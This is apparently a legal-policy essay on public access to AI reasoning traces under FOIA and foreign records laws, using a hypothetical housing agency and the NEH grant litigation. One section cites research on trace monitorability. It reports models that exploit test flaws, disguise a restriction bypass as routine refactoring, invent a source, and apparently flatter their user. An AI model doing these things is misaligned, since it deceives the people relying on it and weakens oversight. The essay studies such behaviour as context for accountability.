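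In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI which people can't scrutinize undermines accountability. Accountability would suffer most where no official reviews the answer. If a system denies a benefit claim and its trace is the only explanation on file, an unfaithful trace could lead the claimant to try to disprove a ground that played no part in the denial.

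### Whether an unfaithful trace would mislead the public

An agency can use the same research to argue for withholding. An unfaithful trace seems to fit the courts' concern about public confusion well. If the leadership's wishes produced the heating recommendation, people who read the trace's long passages on cost would get the wrong explanation.

This argument conflates the grounds of the model's answer with the grounds of the agency's decision. Suppose the assistant secretary read the trace and found its argument about cost convincing. Cost was then one of her reasons, even if something else produced the model's answer, and releasing the trace wouldn't mislead anyone about why she signed. The agency's argument is stronger when officials accepted the answer without assessing it, but then the agency has trouble showing that anyone deliberated.

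The agency would also need evidence about the heating trace itself, because an average rate on exam questions can't show that this particular trace is unfaithful. The agency could rerun the prompt without the analyst's remark, but if the result showed that the remark had changed the recommendation, that would be what the tenants' group wanted to know. The agency would also be conceding that it had acted on a recommendation without understanding where it came from.

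Officials' memos, like reasoning traces, can misstate the reasons for a decision. People wrote and signed the papers behind the census citizenship question, yet the stated reason appeared contrived to the Supreme Court. FOIA has no exemption for inaccurate figures or for memos that misrepresent the writer's motives. It would be odd to withhold a trace for misstating the reasons for a decision when a memo can't be withheld on that ground.

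Traces and officials' memos have to be checked differently. An investigator can ask the author of a memo what she meant and compare her account with her colleagues'. Asking a model afterward why it gave an answer produces more text, which may not reflect how it reached that answer. But an investigator can remove one sentence from a model's prompt, run it 30 times and see whether the answers change, which is impossible with an official. This test requires the original prompt and the same version of the model.

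Partial release can make a trace less faithful than the original. In the heating trace, the sentence about the leadership is the one the agency has the best claim to delete, but without it, cost looks like the only consideration. Marking the deletion helps, but readers still won't know whether the missing line contained a political instruction or a technical remark about boilers. An agency that argues that traces confuse the public should at least describe the kind of material it removed.

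### Errors an incomplete trace can expose

A trace can be useful without fully explaining an answer. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, and lists detecting mistakes among its purposes. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, since a trace may help a monitor even if it doesn't faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs.

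Arithmetic is the easiest case. If the heating trace multiplied $180 by 400,000 buildings instead of 40,000, the tenants' group could spot the mistake without knowing how the model works. The group would still have to show that the mistake affected the decision, but it would know what to ask about.

A trace can also expose an invented source. It might show that a search found no figures on injuries from faulty boilers, and that the model then guessed a number, which the memo presented as a statistic. Someone who read only the memo would have no reason to suspect this. In one case Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model made up a file name when its standing instructions required it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Agencies often want short answers in a fixed format, so a reviewer who finds an invented source should check the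 prompt as well as the trace.

Improper criteria are harder to detect, because a model may apply one without mentioning it. But Korbak and colleagues report that when models manipulate data or exploit flaws in a test, their traces often show it openly. Young describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern held for government work, traces would best reveal the influences that overseers most want to find. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of puzzle, however, and even an openly stated criterion isn't always easy to recognize. On some coding tasks, Astra's traces described a way around a restriction as ordinary reorganization of the code, while Sol's more often called it a bypass.

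If a trace from a grant-screening tool mentioned an applicant's religion, that would be good evidence that the tool had taken religion into account, though not proof that religion decided the case. An investigator could then test whether it did by changing that one detail and running the application again. But the agency is more likely to claim the privilege for such a passage than for a sum or a citation.

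## When the agency's reasoning is the subject of a lawsuit

Suppose a grant-screening tool's trace mentions an applicant's religion, and the agency turns her down. If she requests the trace under FOIA, the agency can claim the deliberative process privilege regardless of why she wants it. If she instead sues for religious discrimination and asks for the trace in discovery, her reasons matter a great deal, and the agency may lose a privilege claim it would have won under FOIA.

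### When need outweighs the privilege

An agency that releases a record to one FOIA requester has in effect released it to everyone. In a lawsuit, however, the judge knows what the plaintiff has to prove and can limit disclosure to the plaintiff and her lawyers. The deliberative process privilege is therefore qualified in litigation, meaning a judge can find a document privileged and still order the agency to hand it over.

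In *In re Sealed Case* (1997), the D.C. Circuit told judges to weigh five things: how relevant the document is, whether the litigant can get the evidence elsewhere, how serious the case is, what role the government played, and how far disclosure might make government employees timid. The court added that the privilege usually gives way when a document may shed light on government misconduct.

The rejected applicant would do well under this test. The trace bears directly on her claim, and the agency is the defendant. Disclosing the trace is also less likely to make employees timid than disclosing a staff memo, at least if the passage reveals nothing an employee wrote. The agency's best argument is that she could get similar evidence by rerunning the prompt without the reference to her religion, but the agency would then have to give her the prompt.

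### Claims about the government's intent

In some lawsuits the judge doesn't have to weigh these factors, because the privilege doesn't apply. The D.C. Circuit set out this rule in *In re Subpoena Duces Tecum* (1998). *Opinion and Order* (McMahon, 2026) quotes its explanation that courts developed the privilege for cases in which the government's decision-making was "collateral to the plaintiff's suit". When the claim is about the government's intent, the privilege "does not enter the picture at all". If the law lets an employee sue an agency for denying her a promotion because of her race, the court has to examine the agency's reasons. She could hardly ever prove her claim if the agency could keep them secret.

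The exception doesn't cover most challenges to agency decisions, which people usually bring under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or poorly reasoned. On rehearing in the 1998 case, the D.C. Circuit explained that an ordinary APA claim doesn't trigger the exception, because the court judges the decision by the reasons the agency stated. When intent is at issue, some other courts count that as a strong factor in the usual balancing test rather than applying the exception automatically.

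So whether the tenants' group could see the heating trace would depend on what it claimed. If it argued that the imaginary housing agency had ignored a cheaper alternative, the exception wouldn't help. If it argued that the agency had dropped inspections because most of the tenants were immigrants, a court could order release of both the prompt and the trace. But the group would need some evidence of that motive before a court let the claim go forward, and the best evidence might be in the prompt it couldn't see. A FOIA request wouldn't solve this problem, because a requester has no legal claim that puts anyone's intent at issue.

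### The presumption against probing officials' minds

Outside such cases, courts presume that they shouldn't examine how officials think. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum fees the Secretary of Agriculture had set. A lower court let their lawyers question him under oath about how he had studied the evidence and which subordinates he had consulted. The Supreme Court said he should never have been questioned about this, just as a judge can't be cross-examined about how she reached a decision.

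Plaintiffs can sometimes overcome the presumption. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute over a highway through a Memphis park, the Supreme Court required "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before anyone could question officials who had made formal findings. The Court added that if officials had made no such findings, questioning them might be the only way to learn why they acted.

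*Morgan* is a weak reason to withhold a trace, because a court can read one without anyone testifying. The bigger obstacle is the administrative record, the file on which a court normally decides an APA case. The agency compiles the record, and courts presume it's complete. In principle it contains everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. But in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) the D.C. Circuit held that predecisional, deliberative documents aren't part of the record, so the agency normally doesn't even have to list them.

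This can leave a plaintiff knowing less than a FOIA requester. Under FOIA, the housing agency would probably have to describe the heating trace in a Vaughn index. In an APA case, it could file the cost table, the complaints and the signed rescission, and the tenants' group might never learn that anyone had consulted a model.

The trace could still matter to the group's case. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car safety rule partly because the agency hadn't considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The tenants' group wouldn't need the trace to make the same argument about inspections every three years, but with it the group could also show that the option had come up in the agency's own work and that the decision never mentioned it.

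### How DOGE used ChatGPT on the humanities grants

The litigation over the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) shows how a court handles AI text when the government's reasons are in dispute. NEH funds research, museums, archives and similar projects. McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* describes how NEH normally chooses which projects to fund. Outside experts review each proposal, staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair decides. An official who had worked there for about two decades could remember NEH terminating only a couple of grants, each because the recipient had broken the terms.

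In early 2025, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), NEH staff rated the grants made under President Biden by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. On March 12, two DOGE members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Neither had previously worked in government or judged a humanities project. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

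Fox then looked for more grants to cut among those that staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions from NEH's spreadsheet and asked of each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by a brief explanation, and to answer in less than 120 characters. According to the *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly groups, he submitted 1,162 descriptions this way. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how the model understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

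These are some of the answers that McMahon discusses:

| What the grant was for | Answer | Reason ChatGPT gave |
|---|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | Yes | The industry's influence on officials affected waste management and infrastructure codes |
| Digitizing Boston Pops radio broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI |
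| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873 | Yes | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | The project recognizes those veterans' contributions |
| Discussions of war literature with veterans and others in West Texas | No | The project "focuses on veterans" |

The model didn't always follow its instructions. The full answer about plastics is nearly 180 characters long and contains the phrase "this description", which the prompt in the scholars' brief prohibited.

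Fox copied the reasons word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined these grants with the ones NEH staff had flagged. The combined list had 1,057 "DEI" grants, but ChatGPT hadn't selected all of them. For some, the only reason given was that NEH had identified DEI involvement. Fox and Cavanaugh then added most of the remaining Biden-era grants, which nobody had labeled DEI. In total, they listed 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40.

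NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the list without being told that ChatGPT had written any of it. He testified that he didn't know who had drafted the reasons or what criteria they had used, and that he didn't consider AI a suitable tool for choosing grants to terminate. On April 1 he emailed Fox to recommend keeping projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, and Fox sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

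McDonald's email suggests that even very short AI explanations can help a reviewer. He could tell that some of the reasons were bad without knowing where they came from. But the explanations failed as a safeguard because he had no real power to act on what he noticed.

### What the government disclosed and what it withheld

When the grantees sued, the government first produced an administrative record of 27 documents. All of them came from NEH, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that the record "contains no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected". She ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence from everyone involved in the decision.

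On January 16, 2026, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, along with a log of about 400 that it had withheld or redacted as privileged. The evidence about ChatGPT emerged only at this stage. If the court had accepted the first 27 documents, the plaintiffs might never have learned of the prompt.

Neither McMahon's February 2026 order on the withheld documents nor her May judgment mentions a claim of privilege over the prompt or ChatGPT's answers. The government might have made such a claim in its privilege log and dropped it before she ruled, since the two sides narrowed their dispute to 96 documents. But the spreadsheets with ChatGPT's answers became central evidence in the case, and the government argued, among other things, that the answers weren't its own doing.

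On February 5, 2026, McMahon ordered the government to hand over all 96 documents. Most of the dispute concerned attorney-client privilege. She rejected the deliberative process privilege for 16 documents on two grounds. The first was the intent exception, which applied to the extent the documents revealed the basis or purpose of the terminations.

The second ground was that some of the documents contained no deliberation. In one email, written almost three weeks after the terminations, an employee asked how to process two applications that DOGE had missed. Another document only forwarded a memo about matching funds for canceled grants. Messages like these are about carrying out a decision, so the privilege would not cover them in a FOIA case either.

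The order never mentions ChatGPT or AI, so it doesn't hold that AI text is unprivileged. Someone seeking a prompt or trace could cite the order to argue that, when the plaintiff's claim is about intent, AI text gets no more protection than an official's email. But that argument is an inference from a trial judge's ruling, which she described as a "fact-specific application of settled privilege principles".

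McMahon may also have gone too far in one passage, applying the exception partly because the plaintiffs' claims questioned whether the government had engaged in "reasoned decisionmaking". Almost every APA case raises that question, and the D.C. Circuit had said that ordinary APA claims don't trigger the exception. The result was still sound, since the plaintiffs also claimed that the government had punished them for their viewpoints.

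The plaintiffs also made some of this evidence public. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, they posted videos of four government witnesses' testimony on YouTube, and the government asked McMahon to have the videos taken down. She ordered the plaintiffs to withdraw them temporarily, then ruled on March 23 that they could republish them because the government hadn't shown a specific and serious harm. She noted that the testimony was about officials' conduct in their public roles.

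Some evidence was gone by then because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used the messaging app Signal, and messages had been deleted automatically. McMahon assumed that the government should have kept them, but she refused to impose sanctions because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and hadn't proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case.

The same rules would apply to an agency that deletes its reasoning traces. Even if its records schedule allows deletion, the agency must take reasonable steps to keep relevant traces once it should expect a lawsuit. A plaintiff with little other evidence could more easily show that losing the trace hurt her case. But the most severe sanctions, such as telling a jury to assume that the trace was unfavorable to the agency, would still require proof that the agency meant to deprive her of it, and an automatic deletion setting wouldn't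 be enough to prove that.

### Who answers for ChatGPT's text

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the termination of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, was unlawful. She found that DOGE had violated the First Amendment by punishing grantees for their perceived viewpoints and their association with the Biden administration. She also found that it had classified grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, and that it had no legal authority to terminate them.

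The government argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the test, and the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had saved because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer. She compared the government to a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the software.

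That answer is convincing on these facts. Fox testified that he agreed with some of the classifications, and he said the Colfax documentary counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". But the answer leaves harder cases open. Suppose an official had instead asked a neutral question, checked a sample of the answers and missed a pattern of bias in the rest. The agency would still be responsible for its decisions, but a plaintiff who had to prove intentional discrimination would have a weaker case, because the model's bias wouldn't show what the official intended.

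McMahon also didn't decide the APA claims, because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. So the judgment doesn't settle whether relying on one-sentence AI explanations is arbitrary in itself. An agency that used the same method for a lawful purpose, such as finding duplicate grants, couldn't learn from this case whether it had done enough checking.

The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced that the court had ordered the reinstatement of every grant. The judgment requires the government to rescind the termination notices, but it explicitly doesn't require immediate payment. It's unclear whether the government has appealed; the usual 60-day deadline passed in early July. The scholarly groups have a separate appeal in the Second Circuit about closed NEH offices and programs (ACLS, *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*). They filed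 it in August 2025, so it isn't a challenge to the May judgment.

### What a reasoning trace would have added

Neither the February order nor the May judgment mentions a reasoning trace, and the version of ChatGPT that Fox used may not have generated one. The short reasons are poor evidence of how the model reached its answers, partly because of the format he asked for. A language model generates text in order, so if it began with "Yes", the explanation came too late to influence that answer. Such an explanation resembles the justification that the housing agency's analyst requests on Tuesday for Monday's decision. A trace would have come before the "Yes" and could have helped to produce it.

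A trace might have shown how the model interpreted DEI. One of the flagged grants was for a whaling museum's new pavilion, and ChatGPT's reason was that the museum wanted to create an "inclusive and impactful experience". If the trace had shown the model treating any use of the word "inclusive" as a sign of DEI, a reader would have known to distrust the other answers too. A trace might also have shown which answers were close calls, which a "Yes" and one short sentence can't convey.

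McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had tailored its answers to please DOGE, writing that it would "hardly be surprising" if it had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to call grants DEI. She had no direct evidence and relied on the weakness of many of its reasons. A trace that mentioned what the user seemed to want would have supported her, but one that didn't would have proved little, since models often leave such influences out. The broad wording of the prompt could also explain many of the answers, because almost anything relates "at all" to diversity.

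A reasoning trace would not have changed the outcome. McMahon wrote that it didn't matter whether the DEI labels were correct, because the government had acted on them either way. The prompt, the spreadsheets, the emails and the officials' testimony were enough to show what DOGE was trying to do. A trace could have shown what Fox intended only if it repeated something he had typed or if he had read it before deciding. A trace would have mattered more if the court had reached the APA claims, or if a single grantee had argued that the model misread her project.

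A trace alone couldn't settle whether ethnicity was the reason ChatGPT flagged the veterans' project about Chinese Americans and not the one in West Texas. The descriptions differed in other ways as well, so someone would have to rerun the first one without the words "Chinese American" on the same version of ChatGPT to find out. The lawsuit revealed the prompt and the descriptions, but OpenAI decides how long that version stays available.

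## Rules between full release and full secrecy

The ChatGPT prompt in the humanities-grant case became public because grantees sued and a judge ordered the government to complete its record. Most decisions never reach a court, so outsiders usually have to rely on public-records law. Under FOIA's Exemption 5, a court can't order release just because the public has a strong interest in a record. But some laws weigh that interest, and others delay release, limit access to official overseers, or require the agency to keep the record.

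### Weighing the public interest

Section 35 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act covers information held by central government that relates to making policy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the act, reads "relates to" broadly. According to the ICO's *Section 35*, a department usually doesn't have to go through a document line by line to decide whether the section covers it. If the housing agency were a British department, all eleven pages of the heating trace would probably be covered, including the arithmetic.

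But the department could withhold the trace only if the public interest in secrecy outweighed the public interest in disclosure. If the two were equal, it would have to release the trace. The ICO accepts that officials need a "safe space" to debate live issues, but gives that argument little weight once the government has decided. It is also cautious about claims of a chilling effect, because officials have known since 2005 that secrecy isn't guaranteed, and it expects them to be robust enough to give their advice anyway. The D.C. Circuit was less skeptical of such claims in the asylum case.

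In a dispute over drafts of the government's childhood obesity plan, a tribunal ordered the release of passages about measures in the published plan but let the health department withhold passages about measures it was still developing. The department appealed, arguing that the sensitive passages justified withholding whole drafts, and lost. Under that approach, the agency could probably withhold passages about the option of inspecting every three years if officials were still considering it, but would have a weaker case if they had dropped it.

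Once the government has made a policy decision, section 35 no longer covers statistical information that officials used as background to it, though it still covers other material. It would stop covering the $7.2 million annual cost of inspections if the analyst relied on that figure, because anyone can repeat the calculation, but it would still cover a figure that the model had guessed. In 2007 a tribunal held that estimates in a study of identity cards weren't statistical because they came from officials' opinions rather than from mathematical analysis of facts.

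Local councils and other public bodies use section 36 instead, which the ICO explains in *Section 36*. A designated senior person must reasonably believe that release would, or would be likely to, inhibit frank advice or discussion, and the body must then weigh the public interest. The ICO defines deliberation as the public authority's own evaluation of competing arguments. If nobody opened a trace, a council would struggle to describe it in those terms. It would do better to argue that release would expose an employee's question and make her colleagues more cautious.

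### The British minister's ChatGPT history

In January 2025 someone asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. DSIT refused on February 11 on grounds of cost (*Response*, 2025). Kyle's account mixed personal and official chats, and the department estimated that separating them in the full data export would cost more than the legal limit of £600, which covers 24 hours of work. It suggested that the requester ask instead for a plain-text copy of Kyle's official prompts and the answers, and it received that request the same day.

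DSIT's March 11 *Response* (2025) contained seven questions with ChatGPT's answers, but no reasoning traces. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on, what digital inclusion means and how to explain antimatter to someone without a scientific background. His question closest to policy was why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons and suggested remedies such as grants and training. The department might have argued that this exchange related to policymaking, but it claimed no exemption.

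The release is a weak test of the balance between disclosure and secrecy because Kyle's questions didn't criticize a colleague or reveal an undecided policy. The exchange about digital inclusion is still useful evidence, since he asked what the term meant and then asked for a definition. A minister who expected publication might hesitate to ask such a basic question.

Later requesters had less success. DSIT's *Response* (2025) of April 10 refused to release four other ministers' exchanges with ChatGPT and similar systems, calling the burden "grossly oppressive" because potentially exempt material was scattered through a large volume of data. DSIT's *FOI2025-00220* (2025), issued the same day, stated that the department held no transcripts of ministers' ChatGPT conversations conducted through government email accounts. DSIT's *Response* to a broader request again cited cost and suggested that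 the requester name particular chatbots, a minister and a range of dates.

Decisions by the regulator and the courts have also mostly concerned whether the information exists. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the commissioner accepted that the Home Office probably held no information about its use of ChatGPT. Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in research tax relief, asked the tax authority, HMRC, about its use of language models. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it to protect tax collection. It later refused to confirm or deny that it held any. The commissioner accepted this refusal, but Elsbury won his appeal in the First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), and HMRC had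 to state whether it held the information sought in each part of his request.

A public-interest test is of little use to a requester if the agency can't find an exchange with an AI tool cheaply or separate it from unrelated material. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* addresses part of this problem. Prompts that staff write for work, and the information AI generates from them, are subject to the FOI Act. If a tool stores past conversations, the public body must search it, and it should move official material into its own records system. The body can't withhold information because it is inaccurate, though it should tell the requester about any doubts it has. The guidance doesn't mention reasoning traces, but a stored trace is also information that AI generated.

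### Dutch and EU rules

Article 5.2 of the Dutch Open Government Act (Woo) protects officials' "personal policy opinions" in documents written for internal deliberation. Larooij and Graus describe it as a counterpart of Exemption 5. But the Dutch definition excludes facts, forecasts, policy alternatives and their consequences. The three-year option in the heating trace is a policy alternative, and its $2.4 million annual cost is a consequence, so article 5.2 wouldn't protect either. The model's recommendation to rescind the rule is an opinion, but it's hard to call it an official's personal opinion unless an official adopted it.

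The Woo also allows the government to release opinions without identifying who held them. This is the normal rule for papers prepared for a minister's formal decision, unless release would disproportionately harm internal deliberation. The housing agency could disclose that an employee thought the leadership wanted the rule gone, without naming her. This would protect her less from her boss than from newspapers, because her boss probably knows who wrote the prompt.

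Dutch agencies have other grounds for secrecy. The health ministry, Ministerie van VWS, withheld working drafts partly to protect the proper functioning of the state, arguing that the public might debate texts that weren't ready for a decision. That reason is much weaker once the decision has been made. A Dutch court also faulted ministers over draft letters about the childcare benefits scandal. One ministry had treated objective information as personal opinion, and the ministers hadn't considered releasing some of the real opinions anonymously.

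Under Regulation 1049/2001, an EU institution can refuse access to an internal document before a decision is made if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making and no overriding public interest requires release. After the decision, it can use this exception only for documents containing opinions for internal use in deliberations or preliminary consultations. The prompt's remark about the leadership might still qualify, but a table of inspection costs would not.

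### Releasing the trace after a delay

Exemption 5 already includes a delay because Congress added a 25-year limit to the deliberative process privilege in 2016. If the heating trace dates from August 2026, the agency can claim the privilege until August 2051. The limit doesn't apply to other privileges, so the agency might still withhold a prompt written by one of its lawyers.

Twenty-five years would protect the analyst well, since by then she and her boss will probably have moved on. But the trace may not last that long, because the agency can lawfully destroy an intermediary record once the memo exists. A surviving trace would be harder to check, because the developer may have retired the model decades earlier. After twenty-five years, the tenants' group would also have missed the general six-year deadline for suing a federal agency.

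Other delays are shorter. Under the Presidential Records Act, a president can restrict access to confidential advice for up to 12 years after leaving office. In the UK, section 35 stops applying after 20 years. Washington state's public-records law protects preliminary drafts and recommendations that express opinions, but the state's supreme court held in 1994 that this protection ends once the agency implements the policy.

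Under the Washington rule, the tenants' group could get the whole heating trace while it still had time to sue. But it would also get the analyst's remark while she was still working for the people she had described. An agency could reduce that problem by delaying some passages longer than others. When the decision takes effect, it could release the sums and the options the model produced unprompted, but hold back the analyst's own words, including any the trace repeats, for several years. It could release drafts with the decision unless they reveal a proposal it is still considering.

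### Confidential access for overseers

An agency can also show a prompt or trace to its overseers without publishing it. Under its own terms, FOIA "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", so if a committee asked HUD for its prompts, HUD couldn't rely on Exemption 5 to refuse.

An earlier overview for Congress, also titled *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Sheffner, 2020), describes a long dispute over who counts as Congress. The Justice Department includes each chamber, its committees and their chairs, but not other individual members, even on official business. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), the D.C. Circuit took a broader view, reasoning that every member takes part in lawmaking and may need information from agencies. The department regards that passage as unnecessary to the ruling and therefore not binding. The dispute matters most when the president's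 party controls the committees, because members of the other party can't make a committee request on their own.

*Murphy* also held that the Army hadn't given up Exemption 5 by showing a memo to one member of Congress. The housing agency could therefore let a member read the heating trace and still claim the privilege against the tenants' group. If a committee asks the agency for a written explanation of the trace and makes clear that it intends to control the reply, the reply may count as a congressional record, which FOIA doesn't cover.

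FOIA doesn't affect executive privilege, so the president can still claim this constitutional ground for withholding information. In a 2016 case about a failed gun-trafficking investigation, a federal judge in Washington held that the executive branch could invoke the deliberative process privilege against a congressional subpoena. But she ordered the Justice Department to hand over the disputed records because the department had already made their substance public. By long practice, only the president can authorize a claim of executive privilege, so an agency can't use it as routinely as Exemption 5.

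Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, have a right to almost all of their agency's records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has a weaker right. It can sue for records, but the president or the White House budget director can block the suit by certifying that Exemption 5 or the law enforcement exemption would cover the record and that disclosure could substantially impair government operations. A ruling that traces are deliberative could therefore make them harder for both the GAO and the public to get.

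Confidential access particularly suits AI because an overseer can test the model as well as read the trace. An inspector general could rerun the heating prompt with and without the remark about the leadership, then publish both sets of recommendations. The public would learn whether a political preference had changed the advice, and the analyst's exact words could stay private. An inspector general who also had the model's first draft could report how much the analyst changed it.

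Giving overseers confidential access to reasoning traces works only if they are willing and free to investigate. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, which gave their successors a reason to avoid politically awkward findings. Confidential access also does not remove every threat to candor, because an analyst may worry more about an inspector who can refer her for discipline than about a newspaper.

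### Duties to keep prompts and drafts

California's Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025, applies to police reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI. Each report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true. The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which video or audio recordings the AI drew on.

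The law addresses a gap, because the police supplier Axon designed Draft One, a widely used product, not to save its original drafts. Without the draft, a defense lawyer can't tell whether the officer or the software introduced a mistake. The law doesn't make the draft public, but it requires police to keep it so that a court could order them to produce it.

A similar federal rule would require the housing agency to keep the memo as the model wrote it, before the analyst changed two paragraphs. That would help the agency as well as the tenants' group, because the changes are evidence that a person exercised judgment. But a copy of California's rule probably wouldn't cover the reasoning trace, because the trace isn't a draft of the report, and the audit trail that California requires doesn't have to include the prompt. A federal rule would need to name both the trace and the prompt.

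Washington, DC takes a broader approach. Its public-records law covers documentary material in any form that a public body prepares, uses or keeps, and the city treats AI-generated drafts as potential public records. Its retention schedule for electronic correspondence, updated in 2024, includes chat messages. The city generally keeps senior officials' messages permanently, those of most other staff for seven years and those of support staff for three. It hasn't decided whether agencies must also preserve the prompts that employees send to AI systems.

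The ChatGPT logs released from the cities of Everett and Bellingham in Washington state show why retention matters, since reporters could read them only because they still existed. Saving storage space is rarely a good reason to delete such text. Two thousand traces of eleven pages each would take up roughly 66 megabytes, less than many short videos. The main expense is reviewing the traces for release, which an agency has to do only when someone requests them.

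Officials might respond to a retention rule by writing less or by using personal accounts. The ICO gives little weight to the argument that disclosure leads to thinner records, because departments need adequate records for their own work. That need gives an agency a reason to keep its logs on, but it won't stop an employee from using her own phone for work.

### Comparing the four designs

Nobody has measured how these rules affect officials' use of AI, so the last column of the table is a prediction based partly on the Federal Reserve studies.

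| Design | Who sees the trace | When | Likely effect on candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest balance | Anyone who asks, except for passages where the case for secrecy is stronger | Usually after the decision | Moderate, because staff can't know in advance how the balance will come out |
| Release after a delay | Anyone, if the trace still exists | When the policy takes effect in Washington state, or after 25 years under Exemption 5 | Small after decades, larger if staff still have the same boss |
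| Confidential access | Congress, inspectors general, auditors or a judge | During or soon after the decision | Small for staff who fear publicity, larger for those who fear discipline |
| Duty to keep | Nobody automatically | The agency keeps it from the start, and access depends on other rules | Small, unless staff expect later release or move to personal accounts |

The housing agency could combine all four. It would save the prompt, raw trace and first draft when the analyst uses the model, and let the inspector general test the model while that version is still available. Once the assistant secretary signs the rescission, the agency would release the arithmetic, the finding about complaints and the three-year option, if that option is no longer under consideration. It would withhold the remark about the leadership for a fixed number of years, unless a strong public interest justified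 earlier release. A requester would learn most of what the trace contributed to the decision, and the analyst would have some protection from the one remark that exposes her.

The plan works only if the agency receives the raw trace. If the developer supplies only the half-page summary, the agency can't preserve or release the other ten and a half pages, and an inspector general who asks for the agency's files will find only the summary.

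## How privilege rulings could change what developers expose

The imaginary housing agency has a raw trace only because its contract entitles it to one. An agency that buys access to a leading commercial model normally gets less than the raw trace, so even if a court ruled on reasoning traces in general, most agencies might have none to release.

### What customers see today

OpenAI tells customers in its developer documentation that it doesn't expose the raw reasoning of the models it hosts. Customers get a summary only if they request one. They can also see how many reasoning tokens they paid for, from a few hundred to tens of thousands per answer. Some settings return the reasoning in encrypted form. Customers can't read it, but their software can send it back with the next question so the model can continue its work.

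Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar system. By default, the company's newest models return an empty field in place of the summary, along with an encrypted copy of the full trace. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening his saved logs to read the model's reasoning and finding 600 characters of code and no text. Customers can turn on the summary, which a different model writes. But Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer if asked.

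For its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, Google's *Gemini thinking* also offers summaries on request and encrypted "thought signatures".

The exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wondered why the company's software had a field for raw reasoning and concluded that it was there for gpt-oss, which gives full access to its reasoning.

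| Model | Readable trace | Encrypted trace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | Summary on request | Yes, in some settings |
| Anthropic's newest Claude models | Summary on request | Yes |
| Google's Gemini 3 and 2.5 | Summary on request | Yes, in some responses |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, run by the agency | The full raw trace | Not needed |

The companies give few reasons for withholding raw traces. Anthropic says only that summaries provide the benefits of reasoning while "preventing misuse". OpenAI deletes encrypted reasoning when a customer switches to another family of models, and calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation". Distillation means training one model to imitate another by using the other's text, and raw traces are particularly useful for this because they contain the working as well as the answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it also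 cited competitive advantage and its wish to monitor traces without training them to please users. In its documentation, Google recommends reading the summaries to find out why an answer went wrong, but doesn't explain why customers can't have the raw traces.

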